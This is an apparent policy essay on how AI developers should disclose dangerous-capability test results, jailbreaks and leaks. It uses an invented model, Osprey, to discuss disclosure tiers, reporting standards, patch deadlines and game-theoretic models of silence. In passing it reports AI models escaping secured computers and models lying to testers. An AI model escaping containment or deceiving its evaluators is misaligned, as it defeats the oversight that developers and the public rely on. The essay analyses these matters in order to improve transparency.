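| One sample question | 1 | The question with the pathogen's name and other hazardous details blacked out |
| Full threat scenario, including the pathogen and the main obstacles | 2 | A general description of the attackers |
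| The kinds of laboratory problem Osprey solves best | 2 | Perhaps a sentence in general terms |
| Prompts and tools that raised the score | 2 | Hours spent and the general approach |
| The jailbreak | 3 | Perhaps a description after the developer has fixed it |
| The other 79 questions and all the answers | 3 | How many there are and who wrote them |

The Forum allows wider sharing of a jailbreak after a fix or after a preset period, giving 12 months as an example. Without the preset period, a developer could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

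Which details a developer should publish sometimes depends on the result. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer says that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because such a claim encourages people to be less cautious, and the evidence for it contains little that an attacker could use. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish only high-level information, such as an overall risk level. The public would then get the least evidence about the most dangerous models. If the developer published only "high risk" for Osprey, biosecurity officials would not know whether it helps beginners with practical work or experts with something new. Adding the two scores and the purpose of the test would help the officials more than it would help an attacker.

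*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is part of a series by an international network of public testing bodies. It similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and developers, but its default is maximum transparency, and evaluators should justify exceptions. The Forum shares information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. For a borderline item, such as the kinds of problem Osprey solves best, the Canadian approach favours publishing a general account, while the Forum's favours withholding the item. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy, so the Canadian default seems better for information that could embarrass a company but not help an attacker.

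The Frontier Model Forum has built a version of the private channel that the flu scientists lacked. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, its members share jailbreaks, information about attackers and findings about dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that the sharing has helped members make their models safer, but does not give the number of reports or repairs. It lists including companies outside the Forum as a future plan.

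### STREAM and what developers leave out

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives a model report one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. It asks for a sample question and answer, which a developer may redact heavily as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. A developer loses no points for withholding a sensitive detail if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as AISI, that publishes a statement about it. California's redaction rules instead require the company to justify its own redactions.

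STREAM conflicts with the Forum's tiers over elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. STREAM calls for publishing which tools the model had, how testers prompted it and how much computing it could use. The Forum reserves most of this for trusted networks, while acknowledging that many experts would publish it. Readers need to know whether Osprey's 62.5% came from one quick attempt or from the best of five with a web search. An attacker would gain little from that information, but could gain more from the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard.

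In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they could assess, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The best-documented Gemini test at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

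None of the three reports included a sample question from a biological or chemical benchmark. All three came out after the Forum had put redacted sample questions in its public tier, and all three companies belong to the Forum.

Many of the details that companies left out would not have helped anyone make a weapon. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used a harder version that asked for all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, even though Gemini appeared to beat them on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others. One of those comparisons was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

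All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they usually had two people score each test separately, and they let the companies object. The reports are more than a year old, and later ones may be better. But the findings make it hard to believe that danger explains most of what developers leave out.

STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, so a report could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless evaluation.

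### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have a well-established practice of delaying disclosure for a limited time. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, to give the maker time to protect its customers. When the deadline passes, the researcher can publish the details even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw.

There is good evidence that publication speeds repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a company had a constant 1% chance of fixing a flaw each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

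That estimate measures the effect of making a flaw public, but a deadline also works through the threat of publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had sent them under a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures are consistent with deadlines working, but Project Zero had no comparison group without deadlines, and companies may have become better at repairs for other reasons.

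Publishing before a fix exists also helps attackers. The right deadline therefore depends on how quickly companies can repair a flaw and how quickly attackers would find it themselves. AI has changed both since these studies, because models can now find flaws and turn them into attacks much faster.

### Capabilities that nobody can patch

The software disclosure model works reasonably well for a jailbreak. Anthropic had a filter against the Fable 5 bypass in place within 19 days of the June order, so a 90-day deadline would have left plenty of time. A public description of the weakness could have followed.

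Withholding details until a fix is ready works much less well when the finding is a dangerous capability. If Osprey is better than experts at solving laboratory problems, its developer can't release a small update that removes this skill without affecting the rest of the model. The developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or limit who uses it. If it has already released the weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards.

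Other organisations may then have to make the useful repairs. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers more carefully, and health agencies could stockpile vaccines. Some of the many organisations involved won't know what to prepare for unless somebody tells them. A deadline that puts pressure only on Osprey's developer won't get these preparations done.

A fixed delay can also outlast its purpose. If downloadable models trailed Osprey in biology by four to seven months, the gap AISI estimated for hacking, publishing after 90 days would give people roughly one to four months to prepare before a downloadable model caught up. Publishing after 12 months would be five to eight months too late. The gap in biology may be quite different, so a developer could promise to publish on a fixed date or when a downloadable model matched Osprey, whichever came first.

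### Whether the headline gives too much away

Even a result without instructions can help an attacker by showing that something is possible. Smyth thought Hiroshima had revealed more about the atomic bomb than his report did. The redacted H5N1 papers would still have confirmed that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, but the board wanted to publish that conclusion so that governments could prepare.

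The size of this information hazard depends on how much money and work it takes to find out whether a model can help. Suppose a criminal group thinks there is a 10% chance that Osprey could solve its laboratory problems, and a published score raises that to 40%. The group's expected benefit from trying quadruples, even though the score contains no instructions. If the group can buy access to Osprey for $20, it would probably have tried anyway. But the score could lead it to start if trying first requires a laboratory and a year of work.

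The objection is therefore weaker for a model that is already on sale, because anyone can ask it questions and its developer probably advertises its scientific ability. For an unreleased model, rival companies may learn from a headline that a line of research is worth pursuing. The developer can reduce this risk by reporting what the model can do without explaining how it trained the model.

Software researchers have also judged that announcing a flaw without its details is usually worth the risk. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of naming the affected company and product within a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private until later. This shows attackers where to look, but it also alerts customers and other software makers that a repair may be coming.

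Attackers may still hear about findings that a developer withholds. Early accounts of Fouchier's H5N1 research made his airborne virus sound far deadlier than it was. An accurate summary could have made the virus less attractive to copy. Osprey's developer could similarly publish its 62.5% score with a warning that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

The objection is strongest when the headline finding itself reveals a threat that few people had thought of. The Forum rightly makes an exception for findings that confirm a specific new biological threat. In that case, a developer could first tell the government and the companies able to block the threat, and give an independent body the full results and a date for reconsidering publication.

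## How people read silence, secrets and official reports

When a developer withholds a test result, people can still draw conclusions from its silence. How much they can conclude depends mainly on whether they know the result exists. Economists worked this out in the 1980s for sellers and company managers, and their models apply fairly well to AI developers. Leaks need a separate model because they come from people with other motives.

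### Silence about a result that everyone knows exists

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of someone selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave the label blank but can't lie on it, and buyers know the seller has counted the apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

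The same reasoning applies to Osprey, the invented model from earlier sections. Suppose everyone knows that Osprey's developer measured how often the model takes over a network. If the developer publishes only "no more than 40% of runs", readers should assume the rate is 40%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". An example shows why such scepticism is reasonable. Suppose results range in severity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible), with all values equally likely, and readers at first assume that a silent developer's result is average, or 0.5. Developers with results below 0.5 will then publish to look better than average. The silent ones now average 0.75, so developers below 0.75 publish too, and those still silent average 0.875. This continues until only a developer with the worst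 possible result has no reason to publish.

### Silence when there may be nothing to report

In practice, companies withhold many results without readers assuming the worst. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use. In his model, they can do so because investors aren't sure whether a manager has any news. A manager with no news can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none.

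To apply this to AI, suppose a developer has a result with probability q and otherwise has nothing to publish. It wants its model to look as safe as possible to readers. Let t be the severity readers would infer from silence. The developer publishes any result below t, since that makes the model look safer than silence would, and withholds any result above t.

Readers who see nothing have two possibilities to weigh:

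- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − q, and the average severity is 1/2.
- The developer is hiding a result above t. This has probability q(1 − t), and the average severity is (1 + t)/2.

The readers' estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two, and it has to equal t:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

Multiplying out gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is

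t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves more generally that a model of this kind has exactly one such cut-off.

| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | It publishes results below (t) | Share of its results it would withhold | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 49% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
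| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

Readers in this model estimate severity correctly on average, but they underestimate it when the developer is silent because it is hiding a result. At q = 50%, they estimate the severity at 0.59 when they hear nothing, but it averages 0.79 if the developer is hiding a result.

A schedule helps by raising q towards 1. In February 2027, a month after Osprey's developer starts using the model internally, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has finished testing. By the release in June, when California requires a summary of its assessments, they can be nearly certain it has. If q rises from 50% to 99%, the share of results the developer would choose to withhold falls from 41% to 9%, even before anyone enforces the law. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, similarly argues that companies are more likely to reveal bad news as an earnings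 announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the managers know the figures.

But a schedule does this only if it requires the test as well as the report. Otherwise a developer can keep q low by not testing, as SB 53's quarterly rule may allow. Readers also need to know that each result exists, because a developer that publishes on time can still leave out one test in twenty if nobody knew about that test. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, it avoided this problem by committing to nine benchmarks in advance, so anyone could have noticed a missing score.

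Long reports create a related problem. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of information, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer can report a bad result on page 180 of a system card and put three good ones in the announcement. Readers should then assume that every result left out of the announcement is no better than the worst result in it.

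### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that published results are truthful. Grossman limits the argument to statements that someone can check afterwards, such as a diamond's weight. Patients can't check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Osprey took over the network in 6 of 20 runs" can be checked, like the diamond's weight, whereas "the risk is very low" is closer to the doctor's claim. If developers can exaggerate without consequences, a good published score is weak evidence, and silence no longer looks so bad by comparison.

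Outside reviewers can make a developer's report more likely to be truthful, but readers benefit only if they learn what the reviewers found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that if a review is announced without its findings, outsiders can't judge whether the developer dealt with any problems. Honest review also can't make up for a weak test. Osprey's developer could truthfully publish the 5% it got with a cap of 2 million tokens and never run the longer test that produced 30%.

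The model also assumes that publishing has no drawback for the developer apart from revealing the result's severity. Suppose instead that publishing harms the developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in apparent severity would, perhaps by giving away trade secrets. The developer will then withhold the worst 20% of results, even if everyone knows that they exist. (With a harm of c, the cut-off t satisfies t + c = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c.) A schedule makes readers suspicious of silence, but that suspicion isn't enough to make the developer publish these results. A law has to require publication, or someone has to reduce the harm, for example by letting the developer redact the trade secrets.

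Developers may also have reasons to keep quiet about a danger other than wanting to look safe. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it is also a sign that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they keep quiet more often.

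In Ding's numerical example, which uses invented values, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A bigger reward for warning raises the publication rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning and the overall risk of an accident rises. Keeping the original reward and adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. About 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others then report the danger, either publicly or confidentially, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

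The confidential channel works in this example because the rival can't see what is shared through it. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement wouldn't have the same effect, since its members are rivals, but a report to AISI might.

A developer may even want to look dangerous. Ding mentions that Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If a high hacking score attracts customers and investors, the developer will publish alarming scores and withhold low ones, so readers should take silence as a sign that the AI is weak at hacking. The disclosure model is therefore more reliable for results that no company would boast about, such as broken safeguards or an AI that lies to its testers.

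Managers also publish bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Anthropic's account of an early version of Mythos escaping from a secured computer may be an example of such disclosure, although it was also partly good publicity because it made the model look capable.

### Leaks as a biased sample

Suppose Osprey's developer has 20 results, 2 alarming and 18 reassuring. Each alarming result has a 50% chance of leaking, but each reassuring one has only a 1% chance, because few employees would risk their jobs to tell a reporter that a test went well. On average, 1 alarming result (2 × 0.5) and 0.18 reassuring results (18 × 0.01) will leak. Alarming results therefore make up about 85% of the expected leaks (1 out of 1.18), although they are only 10% of all results.

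Every one of these leaks could be accurate. The bias comes entirely from which results get out.

A reader who knew the two leak rates could correct for them. Alarming results are 50 times as likely to leak, so the odds that a leaked result is alarming are 50 times too high. Dividing odds of about 5.6 to 1 by 50 gives 1 to 9, or the true 10%. But readers don't know the leak rates, which depend on how many employees have seen each result, how worried they are, how closely the company watches them and what interests reporters. The correction is very sensitive to the guess:

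| Reader's guess at how many times likelier an alarming result is to leak | Share of all results the reader concludes are alarming |
|---|---|
| 5 | 53% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 500 | 1% |

Readers could establish the 85% precisely from a thousand leaks, but they would still have to guess the leak rates. Twice as many sources for the November Axios report would not have told them what share of tests went badly.

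The absence of leaks isn't very reassuring either. In the Osprey example, there is about a 21% chance that nothing leaks, even though two of the results are alarming.

The bias also depends on how the information gets out. The rates above fit leaks by a worried employee, but an accidental leak, such as that of the Mythos draft, can be mostly flattering.

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish totals. If it announced that 2 of Osprey's 20 results had crossed a danger threshold, readers would know the true share even if it redacted every other detail. Without a total, readers can get a better estimate by combining official reports with leaks. If the developer hides the two alarming results and publishes the 18 reassuring ones, 0% of the official sample is alarming. Adding the one alarming result expected to leak raises the share to 1 in 19, or about 5%. That is still too low, but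 it is closer to the true 10% than the official 0% or the 85% from leaks alone.

### How leaks change what companies publish

A leak can also prompt an official disclosure. In Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), a manager who has been hiding a mediocre result may publish it after investors hear bad news from someone else, to show that things aren't as bad as people fear.

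The AI version of the model gives the same result. Suppose q is 50% and Osprey's severity is 0.7. If the developer says nothing, readers will assume a severity of 0.59, so it keeps quiet. Then other companies' results convince readers that models like Osprey all fall in the worse half of the scale, between 0.5 and 1. Readers would now take silence to mean a severity of 0.79, so the developer publishes its 0.7. This may help explain why Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's in July 2026, though they may instead have gone looking for similar problems. It also fits the milder account of the NSA test that an anonymous official gave after Senator Warner's remark.

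Expecting leaks can have the opposite effect. Suppose that q is 90% and half of all withheld results leak. When nothing leaks, readers take this as a mildly good sign, which makes silence more attractive. The cut-off falls from 0.76 to 0.70, so the developer withholds 30% of results instead of 24%. But half of those leak, so the public misses only 15%. If readers also punish a developer they catch withholding, by rating its model 0.1 worse than the leaked result deserves, the cut-off rises to 0.79 and the public misses about 10%. Leaks therefore work best as a check when readers also penalize the developer for concealing the result.

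### What experiments have found

Many readers are less suspicious of silence than the models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or hide a number and a receiver had to guess it. Senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, as theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

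Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out. Suppose everyone knows a result exists, but half of readers assume an unpublished result is average (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the developer wants readers' average opinion to be as high as possible. The developer will withhold the worst third of its results, whereas it would have to publish them all if every reader were fully sceptical. This is a strong reason for laws to require developers to publish particular results rather than rely on readers to punish silence.

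People also seem to overrate secrets. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending what to do about foreign political candidates. Another used two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries (Van Boven and Judd, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, The New York Times). People judged the papers to be of higher quality if they thought the papers were secret. They also tended to think decisions were wiser when based on information labelled secret.

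This effect probably carries over to classified AI tests, which come from the same kind of agency. A reader may give the NSA's judgement of Osprey more credit than AISI's because the NSA's is secret, even though AISI's comes with methods that people can criticise. The effect is less certain for company leaks. A leaked slide may seem more valuable because a company wanted to hide it, but readers may also distrust the leaker, and the experiments tested official documents.

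Anonymous sources can reassure people as well as alarm them. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Comments from unnamed officials could increase support for military force, because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. A company could do the same by having an unnamed "person familiar with the tests" tell a reporter that everything went well. Whether such comments reassured or alarmed people would then depend on the source's identity and motives, which anonymity hides.

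Being open about bad news has disadvantages for an organisation. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments about COVID-19 vaccines that Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did no better at persuading people to get vaccinated, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

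An AI developer making the same trade-off would lose some customers this month, but more people would believe its next report. A health authority has good reason to accept this because it will need the public's trust in the next epidemic, but a developer competing for customers this quarter may not. People may also give a company less credit for candour because they know it is selling something. The effect seems likely to run in the same direction for AI, though its size may differ.

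Studies of "stealing thunder", the public relations term for announcing your own crisis before someone else does, are closer to the choice between publishing and waiting for a leak. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated a company as more credible if it announced its own crisis than if someone else revealed it first. People who found the company more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. In an earlier experiment by Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper, journalists also found organisations that announced their own crises more credible, but they became more interested in the story.

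Developers therefore have a selfish reason to publish before a leak. But readers don't necessarily end up better informed. Announcing a crisis first doesn't make it less severe. The developer also chooses which facts to include, and might use the extra credibility from publishing first to make a selective account more persuasive.

The stated reason for secrecy also matters. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more tolerant if secrecy protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely, and less tolerant if it helped the government avoid criticism at home. People would probably also be more tolerant of a developer that redacts a jailbreak than of one that redacts an embarrassing score, if they could tell the two apart.

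None of these experiments used an AI evaluation. A useful experiment would show people the same true result about a model like Osprey in a system card, a leak or an anonymous quotation, and then test whether they could say what the result did and didn't establish.

### When secrecy is justified, and who may break it

Even if people interpret secrecy correctly, someone has to decide what should be secret. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from the principle that governments should make the reasons for their policies public, because otherwise citizens can't consent to policies or challenge them. They accept that some policies would fail if everyone knew the details. In those cases, they argue, the secrecy needs a public justification, and citizens should be able to debate what kinds of things officials may hide, for how long, and who checks them.

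By this standard, a government can easily justify keeping hacking-test questions secret. It can justify keeping the rules for who gets early access to a model secret only if it can explain publicly what harm publishing them would do.

People often reply that secrecy improves decisions. War on the Rocks, an outlet for writing on defence and foreign policy, has published the argument that advisers are more candid with powerful people when they can speak privately. This may well be true at AI developers, where an engineer might write "we don't understand why the model did this" in a private memo but not in a system card. The argument supports keeping drafts and discussions private, but it does little to justify withholding finished test results, because publishing a score doesn't change it.

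Gutmann and Thompson's approach also depends on someone enforcing it. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar argues that courts and legislators often can't tell whether a secret is justified, because they depend on the executive for the information and expertise to judge it. That leaves leaks as one of the few checks, but Sagar doesn't trust leakers much. An official may know only some of the facts, or may leak to win a policy dispute or damage a rival. The public can't judge the motive of an anonymous leaker.

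Sagar would accept an unauthorised disclosure if it reveals clear wrongdoing, rests on strong evidence and does no disproportionate harm to security. He also wants leakers to reveal no more than they need to and to give their names. These conditions would remove much of the bias in the leak model, since a named person with documents can answer questions about what else the tests found. But an engineer at Osprey's developer who gave their name could lose both their job and valuable shares, so many true warnings would never come out. A reasonable compromise would be for the engineer to give their name only to a regulator or reporter who can check their position and motives.

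Governments also leak on purpose. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen asks why American officials constantly condemn leaks but had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press in nearly a century. He argues that tolerating leaks suits the executive, because senior officials can use them to test an idea, send a message to a foreign government or explain a secret programme without formally acknowledging it. These planted stories are believable partly because unauthorised leaks exist too. If the government punished every unauthorised leaker, readers would realise that the remaining anonymous stories were official messages.

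Pozen's argument is a reason to be careful about treating leaks and official statements as opposites. An anonymous official who plays down a test result may be defying an agency or doing what its leaders want. Companies can plant stories too, and an executive who briefs a reporter about a frighteningly capable new model risks little.

The strongest defence of leaking is that organisations can't be relied on to find their own mistakes. Yochai Benkler argued in 2014 that the people who oversee a secret national security programme often share the assumptions of those who run it, so sometimes only an insider who goes outside the system can expose an error. He proposed a legal defence for such insiders. The case is even stronger in one respect for AI, because developers choose the tests, run them and decide what to publish about them.

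A misleading leak is easier to correct than a misleading official report, as long as the leak is specific enough to answer and the developer can answer it without giving attackers useful details. If someone leaks only Osprey's two alarming results, the developer can publish the 18 reassuring ones the same afternoon, but if the developer publishes only the 18, nobody outside can supply the other two. A claim that an unnamed model is "impossible to control" is too vague to answer, and no reply can undo the harm from a leaked jailbreak that works.
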